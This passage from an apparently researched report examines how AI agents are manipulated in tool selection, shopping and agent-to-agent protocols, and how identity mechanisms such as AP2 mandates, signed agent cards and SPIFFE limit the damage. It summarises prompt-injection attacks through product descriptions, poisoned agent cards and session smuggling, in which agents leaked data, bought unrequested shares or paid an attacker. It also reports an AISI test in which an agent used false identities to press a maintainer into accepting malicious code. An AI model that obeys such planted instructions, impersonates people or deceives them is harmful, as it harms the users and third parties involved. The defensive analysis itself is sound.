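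If the matter is left to sellers and a single boast can win most of the requests, an honest seller with a plain description has to copy the boast or lose business. The incentive might weaken once everyone boasts. When six of eight competing servers in Wang and colleagues' study used manipulative wording, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini all chose a plain one, and their outputs cited a preference for the more straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose manipulated ones. The study tested this with only one kind of server, so it is weak evidence that the market would correct itself. Similar questions arise when agents describe their own abilities on agent cards and when they choose products for their users.

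### Countermeasures

A registry could write neutral descriptions itself, which would remove boasts, instructions to the model and invented endorsements from both the search and the model's choice. It would have to base them on what each tool does, because toning down the seller's text might not work. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove obvious exaggeration from their advertisements, and the advertisements remained at least as effective. Testing tens of thousands of tools to find out what they do would be expensive. After installation, an MCP server sends its own description to the host, so the neutral version would protect the model's choice only if the host used it instead.

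Randomising the order of tools takes little compute and prevents any seller from holding the first position permanently. But it only spreads the benefit of the model's bias among sellers, and each choice may still depend on which tool comes first. It also doesn't remove the effect of wording, since Faghih and colleagues had already balanced the order when they measured the sevenfold effect. A host could ask the model to choose several times with the list in different orders, and treat a changing answer as a sign that the choice was arbitrary, though this would take more compute.

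Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They propose giving agents records of how tools have performed for others, collected by a trusted organisation or a decentralised system. Ratings that count only after a host confirms that it ran the tool would be harder to fake than download counts, but an attacker could still earn them by running their own tool with their own agents. Verified ratings are also poor evidence that a tool is safe, though they are useful evidence that it works. In Mo and colleagues' tests, malicious tools stole information while the agents completed their tasks, so real users could give such tools good ratings.

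Making new identities more expensive would address Sybil attacks more directly. If each false rating requires an account that costs $2 to create, 5,000 ratings cost $10,000, which would deter a seller who expects to earn less than that. A registry could charge a deposit, require proof of identity or give little weight to new accounts. Each measure also makes it harder for honest newcomers to publish or vote, and an attacker may be able to buy or hijack established accounts for less. These measures would not stop ToolHijacker, which needs only one account and one well-written listing.

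## How agents are manipulated when they buy and sell

Agents also shop for goods and services, sometimes from sellers that have agents too. A dishonest seller only needs the user's agent to place an order or send money, so it doesn't have to get any software onto the user's machine.

| Step | What the buyer's agent does | What a dishonest seller can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query and receives a list of sellers | Its description and its place in the list |
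| Offers | Asks sellers about prices and details | How fast it replies, and what it claims about itself or its rivals |
| Comparison | Weighs prices, ratings, reviews and badges | Product images, reviews and credentials |
| Negotiation | Exchanges messages with the seller or its agent | The text of each message, including hidden instructions |
| Payment | Approves an order and sends the money | The amount, the items or the account that receives the money |

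Before paying, an agent judges offers mostly by text that sellers wrote, much as it judges tools by their metadata. The payment itself is easier to protect, because ordinary software can check the amount or the account against what the user approved.

### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The team, mostly from Microsoft, invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another, and the larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

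Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. The researchers scored each purchase with a formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $11 on average, its value is $22, so an agent that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant earns its customer $12. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $10.

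When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. With ordinary search results, increasing the number from three to 100 reduced that total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A dishonest seller might exploit this by flooding the search with copies of a listing, though the researchers did not test this.

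The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some settings. GPT-4.1 compared offers the most, but among contractors it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. (The paper puts the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but GPT-4.1's figures work out at 4.5.)

These percentages suggest that a seller can win orders by replying quickly instead of making a good offer. They do not measure what customers lost, because an agent that takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing. The market might reduce the bias towards early offers by holding offers and delivering them together. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among identical businesses at different positions in the search results, so they may handle a list better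 than a series of messages.

### False credentials, scare stories and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also compared honest business descriptions with five manipulated ones:

- False authority, such as invented restaurant awards and hygiene ratings.
- False popularity, such as a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- Fear, such as a warning about contamination at nearby restaurants.
- A basic prompt injection, which posed as a system instruction to choose this business.
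- A stronger prompt injection, which posed as an emergency alert and told agents not to contact competitors.

They counted how many payments the manipulated business received, out of a possible three.

| Model | Authority, popularity and fear | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version won an average of 1.6 payments among restaurants |
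| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments | Often won all the payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Large increases, especially from authority and popularity | Often won all the payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to judge | Too few payments to judge |

The manipulation was in the descriptions, so the study doesn't show what a seller's agent could achieve by lying during a negotiation. The market also kept no record of sellers' past behaviour, so sellers who invented awards didn't risk the bad reviews they might get in a real market.

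The scare story about nearby restaurants is a lie about competitors that contains no instructions to the agent, so defences that look for instructions could miss it, as they mostly missed ToolHijacker's descriptions. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) points out that a recent classification of security problems in agent commerce has no category for false claims by a lawful seller about a competitor's listing. A filter that removed every negative claim would also remove true warnings, so the market would need a way to check who has the standing to make such a claim.

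### Position, badges and descriptions in an online shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied only the comparison step. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for goods such as toothpaste and washing machines. An agent looked at the page and chose one product. For each kind of product, they generated 500 versions of the page with random changes to positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate their effects from the quality of the products.

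They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U:

P(chosen) = e^U / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its weight by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen starts with a weight of 10 against 90 for the others. The badge raises its weight to 29, so its chance rises to 29/119, or 24%. The table shows the same calculation for other changes.

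| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gains 0.1 of a star in its rating | 15% | 20% | 16% |

(The top-row figures follow from the published scores and ignore the small effect of the product that moves down.)

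GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a page. Preferences could also change between versions of the same model. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

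These effects give a dishonest seller a reason to fake ratings. With GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 of a star would let a seller charge 67% more without losing sales, so the fake accounts that inflate tool ratings could be profitable here too. The "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of 65% to 138%, depending on the model. The shop awards the badge, so a seller would have to deceive the shop or put a convincing imitation in the listing.

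Finally, the researchers showed a language model the sales of a product's competitors and told it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of this came from a few large gains, including 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini. Three-quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no statistically significant change. A seller willing to lie could make stronger claims than these edits did. But the mock shop had no detail pages, so an agent couldn't check a claim by reading further, as it might in a real shop.

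### Tests from 2026

Later studies tested more kinds of manipulation. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text on search and product pages led agents to products that typically cost two to three times as much. In one example, an agent paid $49.99 when the options started at $13.71. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) describes how a merchant could alter a product's image so that an agent buys it even though it doesn't meet the user's criteria. This attack is less realistic because the merchant must know the page's layout in detail.

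The victim can also be another seller. In one test from *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a user asks an agent to write a product review based on recent comments. One comment is disguised as a safety alert and includes a request that automated assistants repeat its claims about contamination. If the attack succeeds, the agent publishes a false and damaging review from a genuine customer's account.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 33 structural vulnerabilities in three platforms already in commercial use. In one attack, the description of a payment service contained a false compliance rule requiring agents to send payments to the attacker's account. Several widely used commercial models followed the rule, although Claude 3 Haiku, a small and old model, refused. The payment had valid signatures and left a normal-looking record.

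All these results come from simulations or researchers' tests, and none measures how often sellers cheat agents in real purchases. The percentages for first offers, positions and badges are for models from 2025. The best current models have become much better at resisting poisoned tool descriptions, and they may also be better at resisting hidden instructions from sellers. But an agent that accepts the first offer or trusts a badge isn't following an attacker's instructions, so training against prompt injection might not change that behaviour.

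### What the user signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, limits what a manipulated agent can spend. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digital records of what the user has approved. A cryptographic signature on each one reveals any later change. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent gives it to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. It goes to the companies that handle the payment. (Older descriptions, including one by PayPal, use different names for the mandates.)

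The agent drafts both mandates. A trusted screen, such as a wallet app that doesn't rely on a language model, shows them to the user. If she is present for the purchase, she sees the final order and signs it. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs open mandates that set conditions, such as a maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable order, it fills in the exact details and signs the completed mandates with its own key, which the open mandates identify.

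The merchant signs the order as well. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of that signed order, so an attacker can't attach them to a different one. Three parties then make checks:

- The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the conditions in the checkout mandate.
- The credential provider, often a digital wallet, checks the amount and the payee before it releases the means of payment.
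- The merchant's payment processor checks that the means of payment is valid for this particular order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary deterministic code, so persuasive text in a product description can't influence them. An attacker also can't leave out the mandates, at least when both sides have agreed to use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping, because UCP requires such a purchase to fail without them.

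### One purchase with a $200 limit

The sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a $200 limit and a $199 payment. The matching order is for one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from one named shop. Suppose the user signs open mandates with these conditions and leaves, and someone then manipulates her agent. The other prices in the table are invented.

| What the agent tries to buy | What happens |
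|---|---|
| The trainers for $199 from the named shop | The purchase goes through |
| The trainers for $249 from the named shop | The credential provider refuses, because the amount is over the limit |
| The trainers for $199, with the money going to another payee | The credential provider refuses, because the payee is not on the list |
| Different shoes for $199 from the named shop | The merchant has to refuse, because the shoes are not on the list |
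| The trainers for $199, although another shop sells them for $140 | The purchase goes through |

In the last case, the user overpays by $59 even though every check passes. She could lose the full $199 if the shop sends poor copies. AP2 acknowledges that prompt injection can lead to bad purchases and promises only that the conditions keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded".

Looser conditions in a mandate leave the agent more room to choose badly. If a mandate lists 20 acceptable products from ten shops, a dishonest seller can try to get the agent to pick the worst one. A seller who knows the mandate's price limit can also raise the price to just below it. AP2 gives the payment mandate to the payment companies, not the merchant, but a manipulated agent might reveal the limit while negotiating.

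Manipulation can also happen before the user signs. If a seller's text misleads the agent during its search, the agent may draft a mandate for the wrong product, and the user may approve it. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers attacked agents that used AP2 and found that malicious product descriptions could influence rankings and expose sensitive data. They conclude that signatures do not protect the drafting process.

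The $200 limit also depends on the agent not using the same open mandate twice, because two $199 orders would each be within the limit but cost $398 together. Under AP2, the shopping agent is not supposed to submit a second order unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A careful developer would therefore keep the signing key in ordinary code that the language model can't override.

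### What a mandate proves in a dispute

After each purchase, the merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the fingerprint of the order, confirms that the mandates and receipts match it, and repeats the original checks. The payment mandate shows whether a $249 charge exceeded the user's $200 limit, and if the merchant sold her agent different shoes, the checkout mandate shows that it ignored her conditions. These records matter because the merchant is supposed to refuse such sales but profits from them.

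If a user complains that she could have bought a pair of trainers for $140, the records of her AP2 mandate show that she authorised $199. Mandates may therefore make it harder for a user to recover her money after a bad purchase within the authorised limit. AP2 supplies the evidence but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others, so a mandate does not by itself determine who bears the loss.

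Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signed statement of identity to an agent's web requests, according to Eco, a payments company. A merchant can use it to identify the agent, while AP2 shows what the user approved. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and, like AP2, it concerns the user's authorisation. The unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that AP2 and Verifiable Intent have both gone to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. An agent with a proven identity and a valid authorisation can still choose a bad product.

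Asking the user to approve a purchase before the agent pays can catch bad choices. AP2's *Flow Examples* allow the merchant or the credential provider to demand the user's approval of the final order, but a dishonest merchant has no reason to ask. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) instead puts the decision about when to ask on the buyer's side. A second, cheaper model reads the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and judges whether the information is good enough to justify buying. If it isn't, the agent has to ask for confirmation. This should help when a listing leaves out something important, but it is less likely to help when the seller has filled the gap with a convincing lie, because the second model reads the same product information as the agent.

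## How one agent passes itself off as another

A signed mandate limits what an agent can buy, but it doesn't help the agent judge whether another agent is what it claims to be. Security researchers use the word "impersonation" for at least four kinds of deception that involve agents:

- An agent lies on its agent card about who it is or what it can do.
- A program visits websites under the name of a well-known company's agent, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.
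- A thief uses an agent's stolen credential, and the service treats the thief's requests as the agent's own.
- An agent poses as a person.

These four kinds of impersonation deceive different parties, so one check can't stop them all. A false agent card misleads the model that reads it, while a forged name gets past a website's filter. A stolen credential passes even a check that works properly, and an agent posing as a person has to convince people.

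### How an agent finds and chooses another

Suppose a company's travel assistant needs another agent to book a hotel. Under A2A, it goes through these steps:

1. The assistant finds an agent card. According to Ghumare, the card can come from the fixed path on the other agent's domain, from a registry, or from the assistant's own configuration.
2. It downloads the card with an ordinary web request. The card is normally public, because a new client couldn't discover an agent whose card it wasn't allowed to open.
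3. It passes the card to its language model. Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Safeguarding AI Agents*, show how Google's sample program does this. The program downloads a card from every address it has been given and adds the agents' descriptions to the model's standing instructions.
4. The model compares the user's request with the descriptions and names the agent that should do the work.
5. The assistant looks in the card for that agent's address and the kind of credential to present. A card can list several addresses, and the client uses the first one whose message format it supports.
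6. The assistant sends the request. The other agent opens a task, may ask for more information, and returns a result.

Whoever writes a card can therefore influence which agent the model chooses, where the user's data goes and what credentials the assistant presents. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, calls the card "the client's only source of truth" about a remote agent. The client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust that agent.

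A card at the fixed path provides some evidence, because normally only someone who controls the domain can publish there. But it doesn't show that the domain belongs to the company named on the card, or that the agent has the skills listed. Fu and colleagues describe how an attacker could copy a legitimate card, slightly alter the skill descriptions and replace the address with their own. The attacker would need a lookalike domain to publish the copy at the fixed path, but would only need to submit it to a registry that doesn't check ownership.

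The same problem exists inside a company's own network, where many agents may run side by side. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares an agent card to a business card, since anyone can print one that says "doctor". Nothing in an unsigned card ties it to the program that serves it, so a malicious program could publish a card claiming to be the company's payment processor. A2A allows publishers to sign their cards, but signing them and checking the signatures are both optional.

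Cards can also change after a client has accepted them. Fu and colleagues point out that a client detects a change only when it downloads the card again. If an attacker adds malicious instructions and the owner removes them an hour later, a client that fetched the card during that hour may keep using the bad copy.

### An agent that claims every skill

In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant tests what happens when an agent's card contains false information. He assumes an attacker has already broken into one of a company's agents, perhaps through a flaw in the operating system. That agent normally receives only the tasks that suit it, and the attacker wants the other tasks and the data they contain.

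The consultant set up four dummy agents with fixed replies on his own computer. One repeated text, one gave the weather, one converted currencies and one was the rogue. The rogue's card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to always pick it. The consultant then asked how much one pound was worth in dollars. In its displayed reasoning, the model called the currency agent the most appropriate choice, but it selected the rogue.

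An attacker in this position could read each request and return an error that the user might mistake for an ordinary fault. The attacker could also return a slightly wrong exchange rate, which other software might then rely on.

The demonstration consisted of one question to one model, which LevelBlue does not name, so it provides no success rate. The card combined a boast with an instruction, and both appeared in the model's reasoning, so it is unclear whether exaggeration alone would have worked. The result is plausible, though, because Faghih and colleagues found that the same combination in tool descriptions swayed all ten models they tested. Strictly speaking, the rogue agent did not impersonate anyone. It used its own name and lied only about its abilities, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong.

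### A card that leaks a booking

*Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by Keysight, which makes network-testing products, describes an attack in a simulated hotel booking. The attack used a prompt injection in the description on an agent card, which the delegating agent had downloaded before any user made a request.

A user then asked for a hotel, giving a name, destination, travel dates and payment card details. The delegating agent sent its model the request, all the stored agent cards and a list of available tools, one of which could send data to any web address. Following the instructions in the poisoned card, the model first sent the whole booking to the attacker's address, then passed the task to the hotel agent as usual. Keysight recorded the network traffic at each stage, including the transfer of the user's details.

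Keysight doesn't name the model or report a success rate, and it sells a product that simulates this attack. The demonstration shows that the attack can work when a developer puts unfiltered cards in the model's input and gives the model an unrestricted way to send data. This version would have failed if the host had let the agent contact only approved addresses.

If the hotel agent itself is malicious, the attacker gains little from the extra transfer, because the agent would receive the booking anyway. The method is more worrying when the poisoned card belongs to an agent unrelated to the request. The model in Keysight's set-up read every stored card, so a weather agent's card could in principle have redirected a hotel booking, much as one tool's description can change how a model uses another tool. Keysight does not report testing this.

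### A hostile agent in the conversation

A malicious agent can also behave normally until another agent gives it work. In 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated a technique it calls agent session smuggling, in which the malicious agent uses the open conversation to slip extra instructions or questions to the agent that assigned the work. The A2A protocol makes this possible because a task can involve many messages, and both agents can retain context from earlier ones.

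Unit 42 used Google's Agent Development Kit to build a financial assistant that served a user and a malicious research assistant that found news for the financial assistant (Underhill, 2025, *When AI Agents Go Rogue*).

In the first test, the user asked the financial assistant for her investment portfolio and profile, then for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of apparently harmless questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually revealing its standing instructions, its list of tools and the whole conversation with the user. The research assistant then delivered the news.

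In the second test, the research assistant sent extra instructions along with its work, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from an attack like the first one.

The researchers saw these exchanges because they used a developer's screen that displayed every message. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final news summary. Unit 42 reported no success rate for either test and had not seen criminals use the technique.

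Unit 42 argues that a malicious agent is more dangerous than a malicious MCP server. Most MCP servers handle each call separately and follow fixed code, while an agent can read the victim's answers and adapt its next question. The difference is one of degree, since a tool can also ask for private data through a false error message, and an attacker could put a language model behind an MCP server. But A2A makes a long exchange look normal, so the victim has less reason to be suspicious.

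Unit 42 proposes recording the purpose of the user's request at the start, then ending the conversation if the other agent strays from it. This should work well against the share purchase, which had nothing to do with a request for news. It may work less well against the questions, because a research assistant could reasonably ask what the user invests in. Unit 42 also recommends that the host ask the user, in a part of the screen that the model can't alter, to confirm sensitive actions. That would probably have stopped the purchase, but not the leak, unless the host treated answering questions as a sensitive action.

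Proof of identity would not have stopped either attack if the research assistant had used its real name. Unit 42 says that signed cards prevent impersonation but don't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

None of the companies puts the main blame on A2A. LevelBlue says the problem isn't necessarily the protocol's fault, and Unit 42 says its work reveals no vulnerability in A2A. Fu and colleagues, who also work with Palo Alto Networks, call the protocol "robust and secure by design" and compare it to HTTPS, which is safe only if developers use it properly. Yet Google's sample puts text from other people's cards directly into the model's instructions, so a developer who copies it will inherit that weakness without making an obvious mistake.

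### Forged names on the web

Many AI agents visit ordinary websites, which have no agent card to read. A site usually recognises such a visitor by its user-agent string, a line of text that gives the program's name and version. AI companies publish the strings used by their crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) so that site owners can let them in.

A user-agent string doesn't prove which program sent it, because the visiting program writes the string itself. A criminal can copy a real crawler's published string exactly. The internet address that a request comes from is much harder to fake, since the site sends its reply there. Several AI companies therefore publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use. A site can then reject a visitor that claims to be one of these crawlers but whose address isn't on the company's list.

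In August 2026, the security company GreyNoise reported that scanners had used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. It examined six names in detail, all belonging to crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Between 28 July and 23 August, requests using all six names came from the same 824 internet addresses, none of which appeared on any of the companies' published lists.

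The scanners were looking for files that hold passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets, which a real crawler has no reason to request. They also never requested robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more often than any other file and never requested a credential file. One of the forged names, which the scanners used in 263,849 sessions, was Google-Extended. Site owners use that label to keep their pages out of Google's AI training, and no Google program sends it as a user-agent string.

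GreyNoise saw the requests arrive but has no evidence that any site returned a secret. Besides a few AI names, the scanning software used more than 1,500 other user-agent strings over 90 days, mostly those of ordinary browsers. The operators may not have known whether the AI names worked better than the others.

Companies that sell protection against unwanted bots have measured how common forged names are:

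| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* | Requests falsely using the name of Meta's crawler, early 2026 | 16.4 million |
| DataDome | Requests falsely using the name ChatGPT-User, early 2026 | 7.9 million |
| DataDome | Share of PerplexityBot requests that were false, February 2026 | Nearly 2.4% |
| HUMAN Security, an earlier study | Share of all requests using AI crawler names that were false | 5.7% |

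The first two rows together make up well under 1% of the 7.9 billion AI agent requests that DataDome recorded in January and February. HUMAN Security's average impersonation rate of 5.7% is more than twice the highest rate in DataDome's data, which was PerplexityBot's. The two companies protect different sites and measured at different times, and either difference could explain the gap.

Their figures also depend on accurate address lists. HUMAN Security counts a request as false if it uses a crawler's name but doesn't come from a matching network. In August 2026, Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in one unannounced update, according to the marketing publication PPC Land. A site with an old copy would have lacked two-thirds of the addresses and could have mistaken genuine visits for forgeries.

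DataDome also sent requests with a forged assistant name to 698,214 websites. PPC Land reports that 79.7% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged the requests. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because most public pages are open to everyone and a site loses little by showing them to an impostor. The risk is greater for sites that give known agents special treatment, such as an exemption from a paywall or a request limit.

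### Stolen credentials and Moltbook

A credential is better evidence of an agent's identity than a name, but many credentials work for anyone who holds them. If a thief copies an agent's access token, the service can't tell the thief's requests from the agent's.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, exposed about 1.5 million of these tokens. Its founder said he had left all the coding to AI. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the cloud security company found the problem within minutes of browsing the site.

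Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service. The site's public code contained a Supabase key, which is normal, because separate rules are supposed to limit what each visitor can see. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read the whole database, including the token for every registered agent. An attacker could have used these tokens to post and send private messages as any agent, including those with the best reputations on the site.

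The database also contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some included OpenAI API keys in plain text, so a thief could also have used accounts unrelated to Moltbook.

An attacker didn't need a token to change an agent's posts. The database accepted changes from anyone, and Wiz tested this by editing a live post. Thousands of agents read the site, so an attacker could have placed a prompt injection in a post from an agent that others trusted.

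Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January and reported the flaw 18 minutes later. Moltbook secured the tokens within an hour and a half of the report, but Wiz then found more exposed data and a way to edit posts. The last fix came just over three hours after the first contact. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had inflated a skill's downloads on ClawHub, found the same flaw independently.

Wiz documents that Moltbook exposed the tokens but does not report that any criminal used them. Uncertainty was still part of the harm, because while the database was open, a forged post would have looked like any other, and an owner who found a strange message from her agent could not have been sure who wrote it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* likewise warns that such mistakes make large-scale impersonation possible and leave identities ambiguous.

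Criminals have used stolen credentials of this general kind elsewhere, for example in the 2025 attack on Salesloft's customers described earlier.

People also posed as agents on Moltbook, which could not check whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person using a simple script. Its 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each, and there was no limit on how many agents someone could register. A reader therefore couldn't assume that a post came from an AI, or that 50 agreeing replies came from more than one person.

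### Agents that pose as people

The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, describes an agent that used false identities during a cyber test to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI cautions that it had given the agent internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the case doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

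Web agents can pose as people simply by sending the user-agent string of an ordinary browser. According to PPC Land, the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity in August 2025 of collecting pages this way, and counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day. Amazon has also sued Perplexity over agents that allegedly posed as human shoppers.

These are accusations, and it is debatable whether the practice counts as deception. If a user sends an agent to a shop to buy something for her, the visit is in some sense hers. But the shop may have different rules for software, and it can't apply them if the software looks like a person.

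### What has happened outside the laboratory

The evidence for the four kinds of impersonation is very uneven.

| Kind of impersonation | Observed in real use | Demonstrated by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading agent | No attack reported by LevelBlue, Keysight or Unit 42 | A rogue agent won a task, a poisoned card leaked a booking, and a hostile agent obtained private data and a share purchase |
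| Forged agent name | Millions of requests, including searches for credentials; no confirmed theft | Most of nearly 700,000 sites did not challenge a forged name |
| Stolen credential | The Salesloft attack; tokens exposed at Moltbook, with no reported criminal use | Wiz obtained agents' tokens and, separately, edited a live post |
| Agent posing as a person | Accusations against Perplexity | AISI's agent acted during a test, but its target was a real person |

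The lack of known attacks through agent cards may reflect how few public cards exist more than how safe they are. In July 2026, Lane looked for cards on 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer APIs (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026). Only 65 providers had one, and 15 of those kept it at an old address where a current client wouldn't look.

Lane also found that ten of the 65 cards fully followed the A2A standard. The true number of compliant cards may be higher, because he marked some down for using a field that, according to Ghumare, the current version introduced. This doesn't affect the count of 65. With so few public agents to imitate and presumably few clients looking for them, criminals have had little to gain from a false card.

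Lane's search could not find agents that companies use only on their internal networks. LevelBlue's attack is designed for that setting, and a company hit by such an attack might not notice or disclose it.

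## How an agent can prove its identity and authority

An unsigned agent card, a copied crawler name and a stolen token all work because the other side has no better evidence of who is calling. Several mechanisms can supply better evidence, but "identity" covers four separate questions:

- Which software is this?
- Who operates it?
- For whom does it act?
- Is it honest?

Most of the mechanisms rely on digital signatures. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a text. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text, because changing even one letter makes the check fail. The check does not reveal who holds the private key or whether the text is true. A verifier therefore needs a trustworthy source for the public key, and the mechanisms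 differ mainly in that source.

| Mechanism | Which software? | Who operates it? | For whom does it act? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | No | Only if the client already links the key to an organisation | No | No |
| SPIFFE identity | Yes, inside one organisation | Yes, that organisation | No | No |
| Delegated OAuth token | The agent's registered name | Only as far as the issuer has checked | Yes | No |
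| Signed web request (Web Bot Auth) | No | Only as a web address | No | No |
| Agent directory | Depends on the directory's checks | Depends on the directory's checks | No | No |

The last column is the same throughout because a dishonest operator can look after a private key as well as an honest one.

### Signed agent cards

Someone who alters an agent card on its way to a client could send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the real agent lacks, as AG2 points out. A signature exposes such changes. Ghumare describes how it works in A2A 1.0:

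1. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It signs that text and attaches the signature, along with a label for the key and, in Ghumare's example, a web address where clients can download the public key.
3. The client puts the card it received into the same form, obtains the public key and checks the signature.
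4. The client decides separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

Because the web address in the second step arrives with the card, an attacker can sign a false card with his own key and supply that key's address, and a client that trusts the address will accept the signature. The client has to get the key, or a list of acceptable key addresses, from somewhere other than the card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, advises operators to decide in advance which issuers and algorithms they accept, how they obtain keys, and what happens when someone revokes a key or card.

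A2A added a signature field to agent cards in version 0.3, and version 1.0 settled the signing procedure around March 2026. Because signing is still optional, an attacker who can't forge a signature may be able to delete it instead. A client can prevent this by remembering which agents sign their cards and rejecting unsigned cards from those agents.

According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider's name is also optional, so a card can meet the standard without naming any organisation. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a website-checking tool, warns against signing cards with the example keys that some published standards include for testing. Those standards also publish the matching private keys, so anyone can produce an equally valid signature.

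### Identities inside one organisation

A company can identify its own programs more reliably because it controls the machines they run on. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an established open standard for this, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, lists it among existing tools companies can use for agents.

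An identity service on each machine examines any program that requests an identity, and may check which account started the program and which software package it came from. If the details match an entry that the company's administrators have registered, the service issues a certificate with a name such as "refund-agent" under the company's own domain. The certificate expires quickly, often within hours, and the service renews it automatically. When two programs communicate, each presents its certificate and proves it holds the matching private key. Each checks the other's certificate with the company's root key, which the identity service has given them.

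This would stop the fake internal payment processor that Red Hat warned about, because a malicious program could publish the card but could not get the real processor's certificate. It would not stop LevelBlue's rogue agent, because that attacker had broken into a genuine agent, which would have a genuine certificate.

A SPIFFE name identifies a program, not the user or the purpose of a request. If a refund agent serves 500 employees, all its requests may carry the same name, including any that result from a prompt injection. An outside company can't check the name unless it has exchanged root keys with the organisation that runs the agent.

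### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

People often give agents their own passwords or access tokens, which is the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST objects that nobody can then tell from the records whether the user or the agent acted. A delegated OAuth token names both. Attribit ID's *Security leaders* describes a draft extension to OAuth in which an application can request a token for a particular agent. It would typically work like this:

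1. The application asks an authorisation server for access on the user's behalf and names the agent that will use it.
2. The server shows the user the agent's name and the permissions it wants, and she agrees.
3. The agent proves its own identity to the server, for example with a SPIFFE certificate.
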